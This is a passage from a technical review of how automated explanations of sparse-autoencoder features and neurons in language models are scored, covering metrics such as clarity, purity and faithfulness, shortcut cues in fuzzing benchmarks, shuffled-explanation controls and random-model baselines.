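*Clarity* measures whether the explanation is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the program compares their activations with those of random natural texts. If $P$ is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, the score is

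$$G = |2P - 1|$$

This is the AUROC rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Because of the absolute value, neurons whose activation falls in response to a concept can also score high. The printed formula counts ties as 0, but SAE features are zero on most text, so an implementation has to count each tie as half. Otherwise a feature that is zero on every text would have $P = 0$ and a perfect score of 1.

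To measure *responsiveness*, the program samples windows of natural text from the top of the activation range and from lower levels. A language model rates whether each window expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The program discards the "partly" windows and computes $G$ from the rest.

*Purity* uses the same ratings but checks whether the strongest activations occur only in windows that express the concept. It is measured by average precision. The program goes down the list from the highest activation, and at each window that expresses the concept, it records the share of windows so far that express it. The score is the average of these shares.

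Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly. Suppose 10 of 1,010 rated windows express the concept, and ten unrelated windows have higher activations than all of them. Each concept window has a higher activation than 990 of the 1,000 others, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33 because the ten highest activations come from unrelated windows. Purity also depends on how many windows of each kind are in the sample.

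*Faithfulness* measures whether the feature can make the model write about the concept. The program sets the feature to several multiples of its highest observed activation, lets the model continue random texts, and has a language model judge which continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

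For example, if the concept appears in 5% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 24% at the best setting, the score is 0.2. Taking the best of several settings inflates the score a little, since some will do better by chance. The program also doesn't check that the continuations make sense, so a model that repeats one word could score well.

### Telling a bad explanation from a bad feature

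Puri and colleagues use four features to show how the scores point to different faults.

| Scores | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The feature fires on "under someone's belt", and the explanation is "belt" | The explanation is not specific enough |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The explanation covers much more than the feature does | The explanation is too broad |
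| Low purity | The explanation gives the feature's main concept, but the feature also fires strongly on others | The feature mixes concepts |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature fires on "each" and on many unrelated words | The feature mixes concepts |

The cause of low faithfulness is harder to identify. If the other scores are high, the explanation may correctly describe the inputs that activate the feature, but the feature may have a different effect on the output or almost no effect.

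Low purity doesn't prove that the feature is the problem either, because the explanation may be incomplete. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to respond to unrelated topics as long as the explanation covers all of them. For a feature that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, the explanation "Korean text" would get low purity, while "Korean text or HTTP requests" could get a high score. A pipeline should therefore try a fuller explanation before rejecting the feature. The table shows how much the explanation can matter, using their average results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with explanations from Neuronpedia and from their own pipeline.

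| What they explained | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Their own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Their own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Their own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

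With the features unchanged, better explanations raised the smaller SAE's purity from 0.60 to 0.69 but left its faithfulness at 0.17. With explanations from the same pipeline, its features scored higher than neurons on everything except clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features with the "belt" pattern of low clarity but fairly high responsiveness and purity. They conclude that SAE features are purer than neurons but need more exact descriptions.

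Clarity also fell as the SAE grew. Puri and colleagues suggest that features in larger SAEs represent finer concepts, which are harder to put into words. Another possible cause, based on Tian and colleagues' results, is that features in wider SAEs more often fail to fire on text that fits. Clarity can't distinguish the two causes because it starts from an explanation. Running the sensitivity test on the same features would help, because if a feature has low clarity but high sensitivity, the explanation is probably at fault.

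Using several scores also reveals explanations that do well on only one. Puri and colleagues found that, among published explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

All of this relies on a language model's ratings. Ratings from GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, matched those from the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the windows that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it. They matched on only 45% of the windows rated as partly expressing it, so the choice of rater strongly affects which windows the program discards.

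### Hard negatives

The explanation "belt" got high purity even though it is too broad, probably because few of the rated windows used "belt" outside the phrase "under someone's belt". Tests with random negatives have the same weakness. If one window in 1,000 mentions an ordinary belt, about 90% of tests with 100 random negatives would contain no such window, and those tests would give "belt" and "the phrase 'under someone's belt'" the same score.

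A hard negative is a window that resembles the activating windows but doesn't activate the feature. For its "neighbors" test, EleutherAI takes hard negatives from windows that activate features with similar decoder directions.

The idea of drawing negatives from a related feature comes from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found several base64 features, including one that prefers digits and another that prefers letters. Given the explanation "base64 strings" for the digit feature, a scorer would accept every activating window and reject nearly every random one, so its balanced accuracy would be close to 1. If the negatives came from the letter feature, the scorer would accept those too, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. An explanation that mentioned digits would score much better.

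Paulo and colleagues argue that this will matter more as SAEs grow. Most of the features they studied fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so random negatives are very varied and rarely contain the same word. Their main scores use random negatives, so high scores don't show that the explanations can separate similar features.

Features with similar decoder directions don't necessarily activate on similar inputs. The features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" have a decoder similarity of 0.74, but a window containing "the" is an easy negative for an explanation about possessives. A search for close neighbours would probably also miss the feature that absorbs "short", which had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction. A pipeline could also select negatives by their text, for example by taking non-activating windows that contain the same token as the activating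 ones.

### What a feature does to the output

Better negatives won't help if a feature has no simple pattern in its inputs, as with the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9b. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing gets 0.5. The feature fires where the next words are likely to be about reputation, as they might be after "the scandal has badly damaged the bank's". To predict this from the text, a scorer would have to work out what the model is about to write. But the feature's effect on the output is easy to describe, because activating it makes the model produce words about reputation.

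Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature and give two reasons to explain such features by their effects. First, the explainer only has to notice a simple pattern in the output, while the pattern in the input may depend on everything the model computed up to that point. This advantage could matter more as models improve. Second, someone who wants to steer the model needs to know what the feature causes, which an explanation of its inputs doesn't provide.

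Their intervention score tests an explanation of effects. Each prompt ends at the first token on which the feature fires. The model continues the prompt for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with extra activation added to the feature. A base language model then reads the result, followed by the phrase "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the program records the probability that it assigns to the explanation. If $z$ is the explanation, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ a normal one, the score is

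$$S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid i)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid g)\bigr]$$

averaged over 30 prompts. Suppose the log-probability of "reputation" is −9 after a normal continuation and −5 after a changed one. The difference is 4, which means that the intervention made the explanation about 55 times more probable. (Paulo and colleagues describe the effect of the reputation feature but give no intervention score for it.)

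A large enough intervention would make this test too easy. It could force the model to write the same word again and again, and that word would then be an excellent explanation. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

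$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the normal probability of the next token $t$, and $q_t$ is its probability with the intervention. If the model normally gives two tokens 50% each and the intervention changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. For each feature, the program adjusts the added activation until the average divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target. The predictions then change by about the same amount for every feature, but the continuations may not be equally coherent.

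On layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, explanations scored higher when paired with their own features than when shuffled among features. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because fewer steps remain between the feature and the output. In early layers, scores were low for almost every feature, so a low score there is weak evidence against an explanation.

Intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The explainer wrote the explanations for fuzzing from activating text, but wrote those for intervention scoring from changes in the next-token probabilities. Because the two scores tested different explanations, the correlation doesn't mean that a good explanation of a feature's inputs is a bad guide to its effects. It suggests that some features with low fuzzing scores have effects that are easy to describe, as the reputation feature does.

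### Output-centric explanations

Explanations of a feature's effects can also be based on information that takes less computation to obtain than generated text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual method, which uses the examples that activate the feature most strongly, with two methods based on the output. One gives the explainer the tokens that become more likely when the feature is amplified. The other uses the weights to calculate which tokens the feature promotes, so it doesn't require a search through a large body of text.

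They evaluate every explanation with two tests. The input test checks whether the feature fires on text that fits the explanation, and the output test checks whether steering with the feature produces text that fits. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. They also found that explanations based on outputs are often more abstract versions of those based on inputs, and that the two together can sometimes reveal a meaning that neither gives alone. The "documentation links" feature on Neuronpedia may be an example, since its inputs mention documentation and its outputs are section titles.

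Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared explanations made from the promoted tokens alone with explanations made from activating examples. The promoted-token explanations scored higher on faithfulness (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). Neither kind is a good substitute for the other, so a feature page should show both and label which describes the inputs and which describes the effects.

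### Whether good scores predict causal effects

Many users want to read an explanation of a feature's inputs and then steer the model with that feature. Huang and colleagues found that a good score for a neuron's explanation did not reliably mean that the explanation predicted the effects of interventions well. More recent work suggests the same is true of SAE features, but the evidence is less direct.

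*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests a score based on directions instead of explanations. Researchers often say that an SAE has found a concept if one of its decoder directions is close to the concept's known direction, typically with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 artificial concepts into eight numbers, and the model represented 22 of the concepts well. Bal then trained SAEs on those numbers, matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction, and presented the concepts one at a time.

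In a deliberately poor SAE, the matched feature never fired for 17 of the 22 concepts. In a good one, it never fired for 2 of the 22, although both matches had a similarity above 0.9999. According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar were inert, but that percentage is 17 out of all 22 concepts, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as passing the bar. In a repeat run with stricter control of randomness, 18 concepts in the poor SAE passed the bar, and 3 of their features never fired. In the good SAE, the matched feature again never fired for 2 of the 22 concepts.

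The near-perfect matches failed because the toy model had placed two concepts at opposite ends of one direction. The SAE learned one feature for that direction, and since its activation can't be negative, it fires for only one of the two concepts. Removing the feature therefore has no effect on the other concept. But a feature that is useless for detecting a concept can still work well for steering. Pushing the model the opposite way along the same direction raised the other concept's output 310 times as much as it changed the remaining concepts' outputs on average.

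Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only 7 passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of their features never fired. One in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%, so this result is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real models. The audit is a single-author preprint and doesn't test written explanations, but it supports an easy precaution. Anyone who labels a feature by its similarity to a known direction should also run the model on examples of the concept and confirm that the feature fires.

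*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* measured interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs, trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. It used the *SAEBench* explanation score for interpretability. To measure steering, it amplified 100 features from each SAE while the model answered instructions, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether they expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

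The rank correlation between the SAEs' explanation scores and steering scores was 0.298 (Kendall's $\tau_b$), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this would mean that the SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with 500 or more features active at once. Explanation scores therefore help somewhat in choosing an SAE for steering, but they are a poor replacement for testing how well it steers.

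Choosing which features to steer with made a larger difference. The study amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and then steered with the features that caused large changes. The average steering score rose from 0.13–0.17, depending on the model, to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because the method tries several groups of features for each SAE and keeps the best.

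The study also reports that the link between interpretability and utility disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this correlation is between explanation scores and the percentage gain in steering, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection.

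Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, each with one average score, so they don't show whether features with better explanations within an SAE also steer better. A user who picks a feature by its label needs to know this, and testing it would require scoring both the explanations and the steering effects of the same individual features.

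## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

A score measures an explanation only if a scorer needs the explanation to earn it. In some public test sets the scorer doesn't, because the way the pipeline cuts, marks and orders the examples reveals the answers. The evidence comes from Chen's single-author preprint of October 2026, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Chen compares real scorers with rules that can use a token's position in its window, the marks on the window and which sequence the token belongs to, but not the explanation or the text.

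Similar baselines exposed a problem in older language benchmarks. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that on six of ten datasets, models given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. A good score on those datasets therefore didn't prove that a model had compared the two sentences.

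### The peak at the centre of the window

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small. Chen chose 500 of these features at random and examined 1,001 runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly all of these runs. A typical run has 20 activating windows and 5 non-activating ones.

In 91.3% of the 17-token activating windows, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, which is the centre. The pipeline marks the strongest token, so activating windows nearly always have a mark in the centre, while non-activating windows almost never do. The rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked therefore gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against an average of 0.838 for the real scorers (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama). The rule beat Llama on 437 runs and lost on 23.

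The position of the peak also gives away the answer in simulation. Predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. If a feature fires only on centre tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the centre of a window and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly at the centre of 20 windows and not at all in 5 others. Then $\pi$ is 1/17, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.89. Nothing in the formula depends on the explanation. Real features average less than this because they also fire on neighbouring tokens and at varying strengths.

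The centre rule stops working when the windows are cut differently. Chen also found 27 newer runs on 12 features of Gemma 2 2B. These use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere. The centre rule scored only 0.552 on them, compared with 0.794 for the real scorers.

### Marks that identify the non-activating windows

The Gemma runs still have a different problem. Neuronpedia describes its fuzzing score as highlighting random tokens in non-activating windows "with the same proportion" as in activating ones. According to Chen's reading of the code, the numbers don't match. In an activating window, the pipeline marks only tokens with at least 30% of the window's highest activation. In a non-activating window, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the activating windows on average, rounded up.

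Suppose a feature's activations in every activating window are 10, 4, 2 and 1 on four tokens and zero elsewhere. Only the 10 and the 4 reach the 30% threshold, so each activating window has two marks. Each non-activating window has four. On the GPT-2 runs, activating windows averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating windows averaged 3.6. On the Gemma runs, the averages were 9.2 and 19.9.

All the non-activating windows in a run also have the same number of marks. A count rule that gives "no" for windows with exactly that number and "yes" for all others scored 0.969 on the GPT-2 runs and 0.981 on the Gemma runs.

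The positions of the marks also reveal which examples are non-activating. The code resets its random number generator before placing the marks, so they fall in the same positions in every non-activating window. The current version of delphi has a similar fault. In a 32-token window, it always marks the 25th token of a non-activating example, while only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there.

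| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Real scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Yes unless the number of marks is the non-activating one | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | Yes unless the number of marks is the non-activating one | 0.981 | 0.794 |
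| delphi, default settings | Yes unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | none stored |
| delphi, default settings | Yes unless the number of marks is the non-activating one | 0.944 | none stored |

The highest score available to any rule that uses only the marks depends on how differently the pipeline marks the two kinds of window. The total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For any such rule, balanced accuracy (BA) satisfies

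$$BA \le \frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

The mark on delphi's 25th token appears with probability 1 in non-activating windows and 0.043 in activating ones, a gap of 0.957. The bound is therefore about 0.978, which the rule in the table achieves. If both kinds of window had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every mark-only rule would score 0.5.

The GPT-2 result for the centre rule depends on which version of the code placed the marks, which Chen had to infer because the stored runs omit them. If Chen inferred wrongly and the marks in non-activating windows were at random positions instead of fixed ones, 3.6 marks would include the centre of a 17-token window about 21% of the time. The rule's score would then drop to 0.880, and it would beat the real scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is compatible with chance. The count rule doesn't use positions, so it is stronger evidence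 that the marks reveal the answer.

How widely the problem applies is also uncertain. Chen found only one SAE with many stored runs, and built the delphi examples locally. Detection avoids the mark problem because its windows have no marks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the *SAEBench* windows as 21 tokens cut around a centre token, and in Chen's reconstruction 180 of 200 peaks were in the centre. But the *SAEBench* test, by Karvonen and colleagues, is a form of detection, so knowing where a peak would be doesn't show whether a window has one.

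### Top sequences listed first

Simulation tests can reveal which passages are active even if they hide the active tokens. OpenAI's data for neurons in GPT-2 XL combine sequences that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. According to Bau Lab's course notes, neurons fire rarely, so random text alone may contain too few activations to test an explanation.

The data list each neuron's five most active sequences first. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those sequences and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, and the rule did better on 287 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 is somewhat optimistic.

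The comparison shows how much of a simulation score a predictor can get by separating active passages from inactive ones, without locating any active tokens. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the sequences, so it can't have used it. A predictor given the true average activation of each sequence would get a higher correlation, 0.288. Unlike counting marks, recognising an active passage can be a legitimate use of an explanation, since an explanation about baseball should help a scorer recognise text about baseball. But this is easier than the task that simulation appears to measure.

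An early paper on SAE explanations, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), discusses whether mixing top-activating fragments with random ones makes activations too easy to identify. Scores on random fragments alone were much lower, but SAE features still did better than the baselines, especially in early layers. The paper also argues that small random samples underestimate the true correlation because a few large activations account for much of a feature's behaviour, so removing the top fragments would introduce a different bias.

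### Splitting a score within and between sequences

Chen's alternative is to keep the top sequences and divide the correlation into two parts. One part comes from predicting which sequences are more active, and the other from predicting which tokens are more active within a sequence. The formula is

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within sequences}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between sequences}}$$

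Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each sequence's average from its tokens' values, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the sequence averages, weighted by length. The share of variance in the true activations that lies between sequences is $\eta^2$, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

If one two-token sequence has activations of 4 and 0 and another has 0 and 0, their averages are 2 and 0. A third of the variance is between the sequences, so $\eta$ is 0.58. A scorer that predicts 1 for both tokens of the active sequence and 0 for the others has a correlation of 0.58, all of it from the difference between sequences. If it predicts 1 only for the active token, its correlation is 1, of which 0.67 comes from differences within sequences and 0.33 from the difference between them.

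Chen applied the split to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The test used 64-token windows of web text in which the peak could be anywhere. Averaged over 49 GPT-2 features, Jev's correlation was

$$0.331 = 0.285 + 0.045$$

About 86% of the score came from ranking tokens within a window, which a scorer can't do just by recognising the subject of the passage. The parts of the score don't add up exactly because of rounding.

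The split is less favourable to Jev on OpenAI's neurons. Jev's correlation was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but only 0.010 of that lead came from within sequences and 0.027 from between them. So Jev was mostly better at separating active passages from inactive ones, and only slightly better at finding the active tokens. It had no lead in rank correlation, with 0.074 against GPT-4's 0.083. Jev's maker doesn't disclose its training data, which could also have included OpenAI's public release.

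### Whether the cues change the conclusions

If a shortcut raised every score by the same amount, comparisons between features could still be valid. Chen tested this by giving Jev both Neuronpedia's centred windows and web-text windows with the peak anywhere, for the same 49 features. The average score was 0.478 on the centred windows and 0.331 on the web-text windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the web text.

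Features ranked similarly on the two sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732. Scores on the centred windows correlated less strongly, at 0.512, with how well the centre-only prediction did on each feature. Chen had decided before the analysis to report harm to the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. It was lower, so Chen concluded that the position of the peak affected the scores but that harm to the ranking was "not shown".

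This result doesn't prove that rankings are safe. Rankings from two halves of the same set of windows had correlations of 0.925 and 0.888, so the difference between the sets is probably more than noise. Chen also ran the test on artificial rankings that mixed feature quality with the centre cue. The test detected harm only once the cue had a weight of about 0.6, so it could miss a smaller distortion. The centre cue also may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the web-text windows were longer and a larger share of them were chosen at random.

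The real scorers can't have followed the shortcut rules consistently, because their fuzzing scores were far below those of the rules. In the stored runs for the first 50 GPT-2 features, each scorer judged 11 activating windows without a mark in the centre and 5 non-activating windows with a mark there. The centre rule gets all 16 wrong, while the three scorers each got 14 or 15 right. This suggests that they weren't following the centre rule, though 16 windows are too few to detect occasional use.

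It is less clear whether scorers used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.3), but this may be because those features fire more sharply and are easier to judge.

A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the answers. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's windows for 360 features to predict which tokens fire. On 100 new features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. The same model trained without explanations got 0.438, so 83% of the score was available without them. On the web-text windows, the model trained with explanations got only 0.193. The model trained without explanations could still read the text, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features as well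 as where the peak is.

### Shuffled explanations

The most direct way to test whether a scorer uses explanations is to assign each feature an explanation written for another feature and rerun the scorer on the same windows. If the score stays high, it must come from something other than the explanations.

On the web-text windows, shuffling the explanations reduced Jev's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013. It reduced the correlation of Llama 3.1 8B, run the same way as OpenAI's all-at-once simulation, from 0.194 to 0.019. Both scorers were therefore using the explanations. Two small open models of the same type as Jev scored close to zero on OpenAI's neurons with both real and shuffled explanations, so their scores can't be used to judge the explanations.

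Paulo and colleagues ran an earlier version of this control. With random explanations, their median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, about the same as guessing. So their scorer wasn't using any shortcuts in the test items in place of the explanations.

The shuffled-explanation control could miss a scorer that uses the marks only to settle doubtful cases in which the text roughly matches the explanation. A shuffled explanation would rarely match the text well enough for the scorer to use the marks. An explanation can also beat shuffled ones without being precise. For a feature that fires only on "stop" after "don't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would easily beat one about tax law.

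Agreement between scores does not replace this control. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding faulty explanations that uses agreement among several explainers and several scores as a sign of reliability. If the scores come from the same test items, a shortcut in those items could raise several of them together.

### Removing the cues

Chen removed the position cue by building new windows. For each of 49 features, Chen took five places in web text where the feature fired, cut a 64-token window around each with the peak at a random position, and added random windows. Chen also ran GPT-2 with the beginning-of-sequence token, without which the activations would have been wrong. On these windows, the centre-only prediction had a correlation of 0.003, and predicting the best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, gave 0.015.

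Chen first chose each peak's position in its window at random from the range possible for that occurrence, which put too many peaks near the edges of the windows. Chen discarded that version before scoring anything. Joining four of Neuronpedia's windows into one longer passage also failed, because each peak stayed at the centre of its own piece. Predicting activation at those four centres gave a correlation of 0.496, about the same as Jev's 0.476.

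Even with random positions, luck can contribute to a score on a small test set. A rule that used the true activations to choose the best position for each feature would reach a correlation of 0.171. Jev did better than this on 38 of the 49 features, and Llama 3.1 8B on only 25. The windows still mix active and random text, so a score on them should be reported with the split between sequences and tokens.

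Chen proposes a solution for the mark cues but hasn't built or tested it. Each non-activating window would copy its marks from a randomly chosen activating window of the same feature and length. For example, if the activating window had marks on tokens 12 and 13, the non-activating window would too. The two kinds of window would then have the same distribution of marks, so TV would be 0 and no rule based on marks alone could beat 0.5 on average.

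Even if the marks were matched, the marked words could still contain clues. Paulo and colleagues' scorer is given five windows at a time. If "stop" were marked in three of them and unrelated words were marked in the other two, a scorer could guess which windows belong together without an explanation. Chen's rules wouldn't reveal this shortcut because they don't use the text, but shuffling the explanations might.

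Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule beside every score, and treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every such rule on the same items. The stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 don't meet this standard. The standard is strict, because a scorer can rely heavily on the explanation and still fail it. On Neuronpedia's centred windows, Jev's correlation of 0.478 was well below the 0.72 achieved by predicting the centre token. But with shuffled explanations, Jev kept only 6% of its score, so most of the 0.478 depended on having the right explanation. A benchmark should therefore publish the score with the real explanations, the score with shuffled ones and the score of the best rule. The gap between the first two shows whether the scorer uses the explanations, and the rule's score shows how high a score is possible without them.

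## Controls with random models and random dictionaries

Shuffling explanations can show that a score depends on having the right explanation, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. A feature may fire on a single word, as in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues. The word "papers" enters a model as the same token each time, so even random weights produce similar activations wherever it appears. A correct explanation of a feature that fires on "papers" could therefore pass every test on the stored data.

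A random control runs the same pipeline on something that can't contain the learned structure. If the score hardly changes, a high score on the real model isn't evidence of learning. Researchers have randomised either the model or the dictionary. A random model tests whether features reflect what the model learned. A random dictionary, meaning an SAE whose features are partly or wholly random, tests whether the SAE's training found anything meaningful in a fully trained model.

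### Random versions of the same model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Weights | Input vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
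| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random, but the same every time the token occurs |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Step-0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Random, but the same every time |
| Noise input | Trained | New random noise every time |

The noise-input version checks the pipeline itself. A word has a different vector each time it occurs, so an explanation about words should score the same as guessing.

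The SAEs had 64 features for every dimension of the activation vector and kept the 32 largest activations per token. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the explanations, and measured fuzzing performance by AUROC. The noise-input version scored close to 0.5, as expected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained version and the three random ones overlapped. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap was smaller in larger models. Results were similar for detection and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. Small differences would be hard to detect with 100 features per SAE, so the results show that the averages are similar but don't establish that they are equal.

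*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports the same problem on GPT-2, where SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model also got high detection scores. The random model's features didn't reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start, so reproducibility may distinguish features of a trained model from those of a random one when explanation scores do not.

### Token entropy

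The features from random models tend to be simple. One feature in the step-0 version fires on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A feature from layer 20 of a re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". (Its explanation, about people or things with authority over something, is wrong, so not every explanation of a random feature is good.)

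Heap and colleagues measure this simplicity with token entropy. They take a feature's top examples and compute the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08.

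Average entropy does separate trained models from random ones. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

High entropy is a useful sign of quality only when the explanation score is also high. A feature with both fires on many different words that a single description still covers. The noise-input version had consistently high entropy because its features fired on unrelated words. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, some features of the trained version had both high entropy and high explanation scores. In the random versions, features that fired on more kinds of token tended to have worse explanation scores.

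Heap and colleagues call token entropy a preliminary measure. It uses only a feature's top examples, so it misses variety among weaker activations. It also counts "trainer" and "Trainer" as different tokens, which makes a feature for the spellings of one word look more abstract than it is. Trained models have real single-token features too, so low entropy doesn't prove that a particular feature is an artefact. Token entropy is therefore better for comparing an SAE with its random control than for judging one feature.

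### Why a random model has explainable features

Heap and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that random weights preserve structure already present in the input. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few concept directions plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

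$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The random layer changes the directions and the noise, but the same few entries of $z$ are nonzero. If "papers" had its own direction before the layer, it usually has one afterwards, and an SAE can find it. This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in a language model's layers, but in a small simulation with three concepts in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after a random nonlinear network.

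The second possible cause is that random networks add their own sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five concepts active at a time, and compared it with unstructured Gaussian noise. For the same reconstruction quality, an SAE needed much less activation for the structured data than for the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was small, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words as numbers, also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

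They leave open which cause matters more. The second cause could explain why SAEs reconstruct random models' activations well, but it probably can't by itself explain the high explanation scores. In the noise-input version, the SAE still found features, but nobody could describe them in terms of the text because each word lacked a consistent vector. That version used trained weights, so this is only indirect evidence about random models.

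These results look inconsistent with those of Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that their smallest models also showed a gap, so model size could account for the difference. They speculate that scores rise with size because larger models get larger SAEs with more specific features. One of their results on the one-billion-parameter model counts against this, because an SAE with only 2 features per dimension and 4 active at a time had explanation scores similar to the standard SAE's, even though it reconstructed the activations much worse.

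The kind of data probably also matters. An earlier study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that many concepts in language are rare, so the sparse patterns in text already correspond to meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the same way.

How features are found could matter too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without training an SAE, and its random control does show a clear gap.

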